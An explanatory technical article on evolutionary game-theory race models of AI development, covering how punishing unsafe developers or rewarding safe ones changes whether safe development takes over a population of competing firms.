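# Punishing unsafe AI developers and rewarding safe ones in evolutionary race models

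## The race game and the conditions in which safety needs support

Evolutionary race models are mathematical models of competition to develop a new technology. In these models, pairs of developers from a population race for a large prize, choosing along the way whether to take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Developers then tend to copy those who earned more. Researchers use the models to work out whether safe or unsafe development takes over the population, and how punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones changes the outcome.

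The method comes from evolutionary game theory. Classical game theory studies players who reason their way to the best move, each knowing that the others are doing the same. John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped that requirement in the 1970s (Traulsen and Hauert 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*). They treated a strategy's payoff as its reproductive success, so strategies that earn more leave more copies. The same mathematics applies when people or firms imitate whoever is doing well, which is how strategies spread in the race models. Developers in these models need only notice who is making money, without understanding the game.

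Much of the work on incentives in AI races builds on one game, set out in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a model because data on such a race are scarce and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee before people use it widely. The same four researchers later simplified the game and added punishments and rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). They point out that little in the game is specific to AI, and that it also fits a race for a patent or a vaccine, so long as the winner gains far more than the loser.

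### A race between two developers

Two developers work towards the same goal, W development steps away. In every round, each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following the precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer therefore needs W rounds to finish if it always plays SAFE and W/s rounds if it always plays UNSAFE.

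During the race both developers earn money from the AI products they have made so far. The market pays out a fixed income b in each round, and the two divide it in proportion to their speed. Take b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, values that Han and colleagues use in many of their calculations. The payoffs in a single round are then:

| Own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
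| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A developer earns more per round by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones (2 each rather than 1 each) because neither pays for precautions. Round income therefore gives developers no reason to be careful.

The first developer to reach the goal wins a prize, B. If both reach it together, they split the prize. B is meant to be far larger than the income from any one round, since it stands for something like dominance of a whole field of application.

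Developers have a reason to take precautions because of the disaster risk, p_r, which is the probability that a developer that wins after skipping them in every round loses both its round income and the prize. The risk is half as large for a developer that skips precautions in half of the rounds, and zero for one that never skips them. In the basic game, only the developer that took the risk bears the loss.

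The simplest population contains two strategies. Always-safe developers (AS) play SAFE in every round, and always-unsafe developers (AU) play UNSAFE in every round. Races differ in length, so Han and colleagues compare payoffs per round, dividing a developer's total payoff from a race by the number of rounds it lasted.

With W = 100 and B = 10,000, two always-safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize. Each gets 5,000, or 50 a round, plus 1 a round from the market, for a total of 51. An always-unsafe developer racing an always-safe one finishes after about 67 rounds and takes the full 10,000, or 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market. Its safe rival gets none of the prize and earns 0.6 a round. Two always-unsafe developers tie after about 67 rounds, and each gets 75 a round plus 2 from the market. The chance of escaping disaster, 1 − p_r, then scales down both unsafe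 payoffs.

| | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| AU earns | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = (1 − p_r) × 152.4 | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) = (1 − p_r) × 77 |

Most of the trouble in the game comes from the 0.6. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the entire prize, and would even if the rival were only slightly faster. If the rival's gamble ends in disaster, the prize disappears and the safe developer still gets nothing.

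### How a strategy spreads

The population has 100 developers (Z = 100), and each is equally likely to race any other. A strategy's average payoff therefore depends on how common it is. Unsafe developers do very well against safe ones and less well against each other.

From time to time a developer earning f_A compares itself with another, drawn at random, who is earning f_B. It switches to the other's strategy with probability

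1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi function, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) borrowed from statistical mechanics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The number β is the intensity of selection, or how strongly developers favour copying those who earn more. At β = 0, they ignore earnings and copy half the time. At β = 0.01, a developer copies someone earning 50 more a round about 62 per cent of the time and someone earning 50 less about 38 per cent of the time, so mistakes are common. At β = 0.1, the chance of copying someone who earns 50 more rises to over 99 per cent.

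Imitation can't bring back a strategy that has died out, so Han and colleagues also let developers occasionally switch strategies at random. They assume these switches are so rare that a new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch. This assumption, called rare mutation (a term from biology), makes the calculation manageable because all developers use the same strategy almost all of the time. The population's history can then be treated as a series of separate takeover attempts, each starting with one developer switching strategy.

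The probability that such an attempt succeeds is the fixation probability. To find it, suppose j developers currently use strategy A and the rest use B. Let γ_j be the chance that A loses a follower in the next step divided by the chance that it gains one. Under the Fermi rule this ratio has a very simple form,

γ_j = e^(−β(A's average payoff − B's average payoff)),

with both averages taken at the current mix. A single A developer has to climb from 1 to 100 followers without first dropping to zero, and it manages this with probability

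1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(Z−1)).

If the two strategies always earn the same, every γ is 1 and the formula gives 1/Z, the natural baseline for comparing other takeover probabilities. In a population of 100, a newcomer with no advantage takes over by luck 1 per cent of the time.

Fixation probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each of its uniform states over the very long run. With two strategies, if a lone A developer takes over with probability ρ_A and a lone B developer with probability ρ_B, the population spends a fraction ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B) of its time using A. The frequency of AU that Han and colleagues report under a given set of conditions is a long-run share of this sort, not a forecast of how many firms will be cutting corners in a given year.

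Often it is enough to know which of the two probabilities is larger. Dividing one by the other leaves ρ_B/ρ_A = γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(Z−1), and because each γ is an exponential, the product turns into a sum of payoff differences over every possible mix, from one A developer to all but one. In a large population that sum has the same sign as the payoff difference at an even mix. So A is the likelier of the two to take over when

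π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB,

where π_AB is what A earns against B, and so on. A strategy that passes this test is risk-dominant. Put loosely, it is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to be of either kind. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule the test gives the right answer at any intensity of selection, so the dividing line between safe and unsafe outcomes does not depend on knowing β, a number that nobody has measured for AI companies.

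### Two thresholds and three zones

In these models, a race is short when the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the income from a single round, b. In the example, B/W is 100 and b is 4. In a short race, the round income hardly affects any comparison, and dropping it leaves two thresholds that depend only on the speed s.

For the group, the comparison is between a population in which everyone is safe and one in which everyone is unsafe. Everyone being safe pays more when

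B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W).

The prize and the length of the race cancel, leaving 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety takes over by imitation depends on risk dominance instead. Adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of opponent gives

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)) = (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

and therefore

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 is the ratio of what the two strategies win. Against one opponent of each kind, an always-unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes (a whole prize against the safe opponent and half of one against the unsafe opponent), while an always-safe developer wins half a prize. The disaster risk has to be high enough to cancel this three-to-one advantage as well as the advantage of finishing sooner.

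For s = 1.5 the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Putting the round income back in changes them only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.775, so the approximation is a good one here. The two thresholds cut the range of possible risks into three zones, and the payoffs per round at one value of p_r from each zone show what is going on:

| p_r | Zone | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Lone AU among AS | Lone AS among AU |
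|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | compliance | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | dilemma | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | innovation | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |

In the compliance zone, above 0.78, skipping precautions is so dangerous that safety is better for the developers as a group and also prevails when they imitate one another. Han and colleagues see no need for regulation there, except perhaps to speed up the move to safety while developers are still unsure and experimenting.

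The dilemma zone, where p_r is between 0.33 and 0.78, is the reason to study incentives. At p_r = 0.6, each developer in a safe population earns 51 a round. A developer who switches to unsafe development earns 61, and others copy it until everyone is unsafe and earns 30.8. Going back is nearly impossible because the first developer to return to safe development earns 0.6. With these payoffs and β = 0.01, which is weak selection by the standards of these papers, a lone unsafe developer is roughly 600 million times as likely to take over a safe population as a lone safe developer is to take over an unsafe one.

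The race is in the innovation zone when the probability of disaster is below 0.33. Disasters are then rare enough, relative to the extra speed, that a population of unsafe developers earns more than a population of safe ones. Imitation leads developers to unsafe development without outside intervention. Individual and group interests again agree, this time in favor of taking the risk.

Safety may take a very long time to spread unaided in the compliance zone. The table shows that even at p_r = 0.9, a lone safe developer earns 0.6 while the unsafe ones around it earn about 7.7. Safe developers start to earn more than unsafe ones only once they make up roughly 17 per cent of the population, and reaching that share takes luck. At β = 0.01, the fixation formula gives a lone safe developer about a 1.6 per cent chance of taking over the population, compared with 1 per cent for a newcomer with no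 advantage. At β = 0.1, where developers rarely copy anyone who earns less than they do, the chance drops to about 1 in 6,600. Safety still prevails in the long run because an unsafe newcomer in a safe population has a far smaller chance of taking over, but an industry that starts out unsafe might stay that way for most of that time. Risk dominance doesn't show how long this could take, because it compares the two takeover probabilities without measuring how small both may be.

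As the speed advantage s grows, both thresholds rise and the dilemma zone, whose width is 2/(3s), gets narrower. At s = 3 it runs from 0.67 to 0.89, with a large innovation zone below it. When s is barely above 1, the dilemma zone runs from almost zero to two thirds. Skipping precautions then saves hardly any time, so the group gains nothing from it, but developers still do it at quite high levels of risk because a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

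Adding competitors makes it harder for safety to win out. Han and colleagues extend the race to N developers and find that the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, while the threshold for safety to win out becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With two developers, this reduces to the earlier formula. At s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five, and the compliance zone nearly disappears. A larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

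In another version of the model, a disaster also takes away part or all of the safe rival's payoff. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost no payoff left to lose.

### Why copying a rival's last move does not rescue safety

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and cheating. A player who cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move can sustain cooperation, because cheating in one round brings retaliation in the next. This strategy, reciprocity, is a natural one to try in the race, where a conditionally safe developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

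Against an always-unsafe rival, the conditional developer moves 1 step in the first round while the rival moves 1.5. Both then move 1.5 steps a round, so the half-step gap never closes. The rival finishes first and collects the whole prize, as it would against a developer who always stayed safe. Retaliation only gives the conditional developer a fairer share of the market income, raising its income from 0.6 a round to about 2, which is very little compared with a prize worth 150 a round. The risk above which the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over AU is 0.769, compared with 0.775 for AS. In the short-race approximation, both thresholds are 1 − 1/(3s).

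Retaliation fails because it comes too late and reduces the rival's payoff too little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round matters about as much as any other, and a long future of lost cooperation outweighs a single gain from cheating. In a short race, nearly all the payoff depends on who finishes first, and the first round can decide that. This is also why Han and colleagues could leave detection out of their 2021 version. In the 2019 game, unsafe developers had some chance of being caught and losing their income for that round, but that loss hardly matters to a developer about to win the prize, B.

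A developer that starts with UNSAFE and then copies its opponent would at least not fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that earlier race models often leave this strategy out.

In a long race, where B/W is far smaller than b, developers earn most of their income from the individual rounds, so reciprocity becomes effective again and the speed advantage no longer determines whether safety is better for the group. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, safety is collectively better only when p_r exceeds 0.5, but conditionally safe developers can resist unsafe ones when it exceeds 0.25. Between those values, developers can end up so careful that they earn less, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy there should encourage risk-taking.

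### What "collectively better" counts

In these papers, "collectively better" and "social welfare" refer to the average payoff of the developers in the population. This average excludes users, bystanders and anyone else an unsafe system might hurt, so harm to them would have to be added as a separate term. A technology could therefore be well inside the innovation zone and still leave the public worse off.

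The innovation zone also depends on counting payoffs per round. If payoffs are added up over a whole race instead, two safe developers get 5,100 each. Two unsafe ones get about 5,133 each if no disaster occurs, which is only slightly more because they split the same prize and just reach it sooner. Safety is then collectively better once p_r exceeds about 0.01, and the innovation zone almost disappears. The threshold for safety to prevail by imitation would also fall, to about 0.66, so the dilemma zone would cover nearly all values of p_r below that.

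Counting payoffs per round is reasonable if a developer who finishes early can go straight on to another race with a similar prize, or if having the technology sooner is valuable in itself. It is harder to defend if the prize comes only once, as lasting dominance of a field seems to. Han and colleagues nonetheless count per round, and their definition of over-regulation depends on this choice. They define it as punishment that reduces unsafe development in the innovation zone, where unsafe development raises the developers' average payoff per round.

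## Punishment by rivals: slowing down an unsafe developer

Han and colleagues studied a punishment that slows an unsafe developer down, because copying the developer's last move does not stop it from reaching the prize first.

A third strategy is the punisher (PS), which plays SAFE in every round. If its rival also plays SAFE, it behaves exactly like an always-safe developer, so two punishers earn the same 51 a round as two always-safe developers. If the rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by s_β in the next round, which also cuts its own speed by s_α. The rival then moves at s − s_β and the punisher at 1 − s_α. The cuts do not accumulate, however many times the rival plays UNSAFE. An always-unsafe developer never changes its behaviour, so when it faces a punisher, both move at their reduced speeds from the second round to the end.

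In practice, slowing a rival could mean reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to share knowledge and collaborate with it. Han and colleagues note that a company might also slow a competitor for bad reasons, for example with a cyberattack to get ahead. Their model leaves this out by assuming that only safe developers punish, that they do so only after an unsafe move, and that they never miss an unsafe move or mistake a safe one for unsafe. The two speed losses are free parameters, which they do not estimate from real cases. It is therefore unknown how much a press report or a broken partnership slows a company down, and most of the results below depend on this.

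The table shows what happens when a punisher meets an always-unsafe developer in the running example (s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1).

| Speed lost by punisher and rival | Speeds from round 2 | Outcome | PS earns per round | AU earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no punishment | 1 and 1.5 | AU wins after about 67 rounds | 0.6 | (1 − p_r) × 152.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | AU wins after 198 rounds | −1.0 | (1 − p_r) × 54.5 |
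| 1.5 and 1.5 | both stopped | nobody wins | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | PS wins after about 142 rounds | 71.5 | 1.7 |

### When both sides lose the same speed

Suppose that the punisher gives up as much speed as it takes away, so that s_α = s_β. If this loss is at least s, neither developer makes further progress. (The model also treats a loss greater than a developer's speed as a stop, rather than letting it undo earlier work.) The race never ends, the market income of both falls to zero, and the punisher keeps paying c for its precautions. Averaged over an endless race, the punisher earns −c and the unsafe developer earns nothing.

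With the market income left out, PS is risk-dominant over AU when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W),

or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the same threshold that separates the innovation zone from the dilemma zone. Stopping the race prevents the unsafe developer from winning the whole prize against a safe opponent. Each strategy then gets only the half prize it earns against its own kind, so risk dominance depends on the same comparison as the group's welfare. PS is therefore risk-dominant over AU throughout the dilemma zone. For s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33, or 0.35 when market income and the cost of precautions are included.

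A smaller loss leaves the unsafe developer moving. Because both sides have slowed by the same amount, it is still faster than the punisher by s − 1 and still wins, only later. In the first round, before any punishment, it covers s steps. It has W − s steps left and covers them at speed s − s_α, so the race lasts

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. The unsafe developer's prize is now worth B/r a round against a punisher, and the punisher gets none of it. PS is risk-dominant when

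B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + B/r).

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives 1 > (1 − p_r)(s + 2W/r), and therefore

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With no punishment, r is W/s and the threshold is the old one, 1 − 1/(3s). As the loss approaches s, r grows without limit and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5 and a loss of 1.125, r is 98.875/0.375, or about 264 rounds, so 2W/r is about 0.76 and the threshold is 1 − 1/2.26, or about 0.56. Including market income raises the threshold slightly, to 0.58.

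| Speed each side loses | Speed of the unsafe rival | Rounds until it wins | PS risk-dominant over AU when p_r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 89 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1.125 | 0.375 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0 | never wins | 0.33 |

Under the formula, the condition is easier to meet when r is larger, although Han and colleagues write that it is easier when r is smaller. A longer race spreads the unsafe developer's prize over more rounds, so each round is worth less and the threshold is lower. Their practical conclusion that the strongest punishment works best still holds, because r rises with the loss of speed.

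The punisher's own loss appears in this formula only because Han and colleagues set it equal to the rival's loss. A punisher that would lose the race anyway earns almost nothing at any speed, so the threshold depends on how much the rival slows down. Even if the punisher loses twice as much speed as the rival (s_α = 1, s_β = 0.5), the unsafe developer needs about 100 rounds instead of 67, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.72, which makes safety easier to sustain.

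In the model, slowing an unsafe developer without stopping it hurts that developer only because payoffs are calculated per round. The developer still wins 10,000, in round 198 rather than round 67, and collects market income for longer. If developers cared about their total payoff from a race, equal losses of 1 would raise the threshold from about 0.66 to about 0.69, because the punisher would spend the longer race paying for precautions while earning nothing. Delay therefore deters only developers that care how long the race takes. To deter others, punishment has to change who wins or prevent anyone from winning.

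### When the punisher wins the race

A punisher can win if it takes away more speed than it gives up. If punishing slows the punisher by s_α = 0.3 and its unsafe rival by s_β = 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 from the second round and the rival at 0.5. The rival is half a step ahead when punishment begins because the first round goes unpunished. The punisher gains 0.2 of a step in each later round, passes the rival in the fourth round and finishes after about 142 rounds.

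The safe developer then collects the whole prize. The prize plus its market income, minus the cost of precautions, comes to 10,189 over the race, or about 71.5 a round. That is more than the 51 a round it earns against another safe developer, because the two split the prize. The unsafe developer earns about 1.7 a round, and the disaster risk does not affect its payoff because it did not win.

The punisher overtakes only if the gap between the two speed losses, s_β − s_α, is larger than the rival's original speed advantage, which is 0.5 here. The gap must exceed 0.5 by a small margin so that the punisher can make up the half step it lost in the first round. If s_α rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while s_β stays at 1, both developers move at 0.5 and the rival keeps its half-step lead for nearly 200 rounds. The rival then takes the entire prize, and the punisher's payoff drops from 71.5 a round to about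 1. Near this threshold, the punisher's own speed loss determines who wins, although it hardly mattered when the punisher was bound to lose.

Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time a population of AS, AU and PS developers spends using each strategy, at β = 0.01. In the compliance zone, at p_r = 0.9, punishment makes no difference to safety, with AU at 0 per cent and AS and PS at 50 per cent each. In the dilemma zone, at p_r = 0.75, it makes a large difference. A population of only AS and AU would spend about 96 per cent of its time unsafe. With punishers present and equal losses of 1, Han and colleagues report 34 per cent for AU, 31 per cent for AS and 35 per cent for PS. Applying the fixation formula to the payoffs in the first table gives about half for AU, so the exact figure is doubtful, but both figures are far below 96 per cent.

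Unsafe development falls most when s_α is small and s_β is large. With s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 at the same risk, the same recalculation gives about 0.2 per cent for AU. Punishment this effective also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, where such development benefits the developers as a group.

### Why inefficient punishment helps here

Researchers usually study punishment in a public goods game. Each member decides whether to pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. Members who pay nothing end up with more money than those who pay. Punishers pay into the pot and also spend money to fine members who didn't.

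In that setting, a punisher who gives up as much as it takes away achieves nothing. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) gives the condition for punishers to be risk-dominant over non-contributors. If each contribution is 1, the group has N members and the pot grows by a factor m, the fine must exceed the cost of imposing it by at least

2(N − m)/(N(N − 1)).

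In a group of five whose pot triples, the fine has to exceed its cost to the punisher by 0.2. A fine of 100 that costs 100 fails this test, as does a fine of 1 that costs 1, because the fine lowers the non-contributor's payoff by as much as the cost lowers the punisher's. In the race, by contrast, raising both losses together from 0 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.33.

The ratio of punishment's cost to its effect also matters in ordinary cooperation games. In the simulations in *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, a higher fine and a lower cost of fining allowed cooperation to evolve in games where the pot grew by less. Egas and Riedl, cited in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, found in experiments that the effect of punishment depends strongly on its cost relative to its impact.

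The race is different because the same loss of speed reduces the unsafe developer's payoff far more than the punisher's, since the punisher was already likely to lose the race. If punishment stops them both at p_r = 0.6, the unsafe developer's payoff falls by 61 a round and the punisher's by 1.6, a ratio of about 38 to 1. If both instead lose 1 unit of speed, the unsafe developer still wins eventually, but it loses 39 a round and the punisher again loses 1.6. Punishment that looks inefficient when measured in speed is therefore very efficient when measured in payoffs, and imitation depends on payoffs.

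Han and colleagues contrast races, where even highly inefficient punishment can improve safety, with social dilemmas, where only highly cost-efficient punishment promotes cooperation. The claim about social dilemmas is too strong if risk dominance is the standard, because the public goods condition requires a fine only somewhat larger than its cost, and the required difference shrinks as the group grows. The claim about races holds for risk dominance, but risk dominance does not establish how likely a lone punisher is to take over.

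### Whether a lone punisher can get started

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) explains why, in an ordinary public goods game, a lone punisher earns less than the non-contributors who make up the rest of the population. Almost none of them ever meet the punisher, so on average they earn nothing and pay nothing. The punisher pays its contribution and then pays again to fine everyone else in its group. Punishers can persist only once there are enough of them, and more efficient punishment lowers the number required.

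The race has the same difficulty when punishment stops both sides. Han and colleagues do not report the takeover probability for this case, but the fixation formula gives it. Take p_r = 0.6, β = 0.01 and 100 developers, all always-unsafe except for j punishers. A punisher earns 51 against each of the other j − 1 punishers and −1 against each of the 100 − j unsafe developers. An unsafe developer earns 0 against a punisher and 30.8 against each of the other 99 − j unsafe developers. On average, a punisher earns more than an unsafe developer by

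[51(j − 1) − (100 − j) − 30.8(99 − j)]/99 ≈ 0.836j − 32.3.

For a single punisher the difference is −31.5. Punishers do worse than the developers around them until there are 39 of them.

Each γ_j in the fixation formula is e raised to the power of −0.01 times this difference. At j = 1 it is 1.37, so the lone punisher is 37 per cent more likely to give up its strategy than to gain a follower. γ_j stays above 1 up to j = 38, where the running product peaks at about 440. Adding 1 to the sum of all 99 running products gives about 12,050. The lone punisher therefore takes over with probability 1/12,050, or about 8 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

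PS is nonetheless risk-dominant over AU here, by a wide margin. A lone unsafe developer takes over a population of punishers with a probability of about 7 in a billion, while a lone punisher is some 12,000 times more likely to take over an unsafe population. The punisher's chance is also nearly half a million times that of a lone always-safe developer facing the same unsafe population, but it is still about 120 times lower than if luck alone decided the outcome.

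A stricter test than risk dominance asks whether a newcomer does better than luck. In the form that *Advantageous punishers in nature* (2010) gives, it counts encounters with the established strategy twice:

π_AA + 2π_AB > π_BA + 2π_BB,

where A is the newcomer's strategy. The extra weight reflects the fact that a newcomer's early encounters, when it is most likely to die out, are nearly all with the other side. For a punisher that stops the race, the test requires 51 − 2 to exceed 2 × 77 × (1 − p_r), so p_r has to be above 0.68, compared with 0.35 for risk dominance. Even this is too generous, because the test assumes that earnings barely affect whom developers copy. At β = 0.01, the full formula puts the lone punisher ahead of luck only when p_r exceeds about 0.85, which is inside the compliance zone. Nowhere in the dilemma zone does it do better than a newcomer with no advantage.

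Stronger selection makes takeover even less likely. At β = 0.1 and p_r = 0.6, its probability is below 10⁻²⁷. PS is still risk-dominant, but a population of unsafe developers would in practice stay unsafe, because punishers would need to start with about two fifths of the population and developers in this model change strategy one at a time.

A punisher that can overtake its rival does not have this problem. With losses of 0.3 and 1, a lone punisher at p_r = 0.6 earns 71.5 a round, while the unsafe developers around it earn about 31. Others copy it from the start, and it takes over with a probability of about 34 per cent. Whether punishment gets established therefore depends heavily on efficiency in speed, which risk dominance does not require.

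Later calculations by the same group, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), are consistent with this. They compare the two kinds of punishment at β = 1, where developers almost always copy whoever earns more. When punisher and punished both lose 1 and developers cannot pledge safety beforehand, unsafe development remains common in a large part of the dilemma zone. Safety is more common there when the punisher loses 0.3 and the punished developer loses 1. Even so, punishers who have driven out unsafe development can drift into leaving punishment to others, because being ready to punish brings no advantage in a safe population.

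## Reward by rivals: speeding up a safe developer

Safe developers can also help one another, which increases the benefit of playing safe without punishing unsafe rivals. The rewarder (RS), from the same 2021 paper as the punisher, plays SAFE in every round. If its rival played SAFE in the previous round, the rewarder raises the rival's speed by s_β and gives up s_α of its own. As with punishment, the effect stays the same size throughout the race. Han and colleagues use the reward to represent support for a safety-conscious competitor, such as sharing knowledge or staff.

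A rewarder does nothing to an unsafe rival, which keeps its speed s and wins the prize as usual. Two rewarders each give a boost and receive one, so both move at 1 + s_β − s_α. Against an always-safe developer the help goes only one way. The always-safe developer moves at 1 + s_β, the rewarder at 1 − s_α, and the always-safe developer takes the whole prize. The payoffs per round are:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against RS |
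|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c | (1 + s_β)B/W + b/2 − c |
| AU earns | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) |
| RS earns | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c | (1 + s_β − s_α)B/(2W) + b/2 − c |

The matrix makes two simplifications that matter little in a short race. It applies the boost from the first round, and it divides the market income equally between two safe developers even when one is faster. The bottom right entry also assumes that two rewarders make some progress, which means 1 + s_β is greater than s_α.

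Han and colleagues single out a case with s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 and p_r = 0.75. With the other values of the running example, the matrix becomes:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
| AU earns | 38.1 | 19.3 | 38.1 |
| RS earns | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

An always-safe developer earns at least as much as a rewarder against every opponent, so rewarders can't keep always-safe developers from replacing them. Reward can therefore help safety only if rewarders are better than always-safe developers at displacing unsafe ones.

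### How much speed a reward has to create

Adding up what RS and AU earn against both kinds of opponent, and leaving out market income, RS is risk-dominant over AU when

(1 + s_β − s_α) × B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

or

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Only the difference s_β − s_α, the net gain in speed, appears in this condition. If the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), the same as for always-safe developers. A reward that costs more speed than it provides makes the rewarder worse than a plain safe developer at resisting AU. For s = 1.5 the thresholds are:

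| Net gain in speed | Speed of two rewarders | RS risk-dominant over AU when p_r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |

Market income changes these figures by less than 0.01. A net gain of 2 lowers the threshold to 1 − 3/(3s) = 1 − 1/s, the bottom of the dilemma zone, for any s. Two rewarders moving at speed 3 earn the prize three times as fast as two ordinary safe developers, which cancels the unsafe developer's three-to-one advantage.

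The required speedup is large. Reward doesn't reduce the unsafe developer's winnings, so the whole difference has to come from raising what safe developers earn from each other. Punishment lowers the threshold even when both sides lose the same amount, because it cuts into the unsafe developer's winnings.

This result also depends on counting payoffs per round. Two rewarders with a net gain of 1.5 finish in about 40 rounds instead of 100, but they still split the same 10,000. If developers cared about their total payoff from a race, the threshold would stay at about two thirds whatever the net gain, and mutual reward would gain them almost nothing.

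Laboratory experiments have found a similar difference between rewards that only transfer value and rewards that create it. In *On the (in)effectiveness of rewards in sustaining cooperation*, Vyrastekova and van Soest (2008) had 80 students in groups of five draw on a shared resource that they could overuse. After 15 rounds without rewards, the students played 15 more in which they could send each other tokens. Each token took one point from the sender and gave the recipient one point in half of the groups and three points in the others. The tokens clearly reduced overuse when they gave the recipient three points, but made no detectable difference when they gave only one.

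The experiment agrees only partly with the race model, because its participants could cut back to attract rewards. In the model, an always-unsafe developer keeps playing UNSAFE until it copies someone who earns more, so the prospect of a reward has no direct effect on anyone's conduct.

### Why rewarders are rare and still useful

When reward is efficient enough, the population goes round in a cycle from AS to AU to RS and back to AS. In the case with p_r = 0.75 and speeds of 1.5 and 3, the fixation formula at β = 0.01 shows how likely each step is:

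| Newcomer | Established strategy | Probability of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| AU | AS | about 1 in 520 |
| AS | AU | about 1 in 12,600 |
| RS | AU | about 1 in 135 |
| AS | RS | about 94 in 100 |

A lone rewarder is about 94 times as likely as a lone always-safe developer to take over an unsafe population. Once rewarders are established, an always-safe newcomer receives their help without helping them in return, and almost certainly displaces them.

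With these takeover probabilities, the population is made up mostly of always-safe developers about 79 per cent of the time, always-unsafe developers 20 per cent of the time and rewarders 0.2 per cent of the time. Without rewarders, it would be mostly unsafe about 96 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues describe the rewarder as a catalyst for safe behaviour, which fits these numbers well.

A lone rewarder still earns only 0.6 a round, while the unsafe developers around it earn about 19. It spends nothing, because it meets nobody to reward. It begins to profit only when it meets other rewarders. Rewarders earn 126 from each other, so they earn more than unsafe developers once there are 19 of them in the population of 100. Always-safe developers earn only 51 from each other and would need 61.

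Rewards work best when s_α and s_β are both large, but the calculation does not support a further reason Han and colleagues give for this. They argue that large values strengthen the step from RS to AS enough to overcome the step from AS to AU. If always-safe newcomers had a 1 per cent chance of displacing rewarders, instead of 94 per cent, the population would spend more time rewarding and slightly less time unsafe (about 18 per cent instead of 20). Safety depends on how easily rewarders displace unsafe developers, which depends on the net gain.

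The cycle also means that the thresholds in the previous table overstate how well rewards work. With a net gain of 1.5, RS is risk-dominant over AU at any p_r above about 0.44. Yet in the same calculation, the population's unsafe share is 84 per cent when p_r is 0.7 and above 99 per cent when it is 0.6. Always-safe developers soon replace any rewarders that take over, and have no defence against the next unsafe newcomer. At lower risk, that newcomer succeeds more often and rewarders find it harder to get started. Even with a net gain of 2, which makes RS risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone, the population is unsafe more than 99 per cent of the time at p_r = 0.6.

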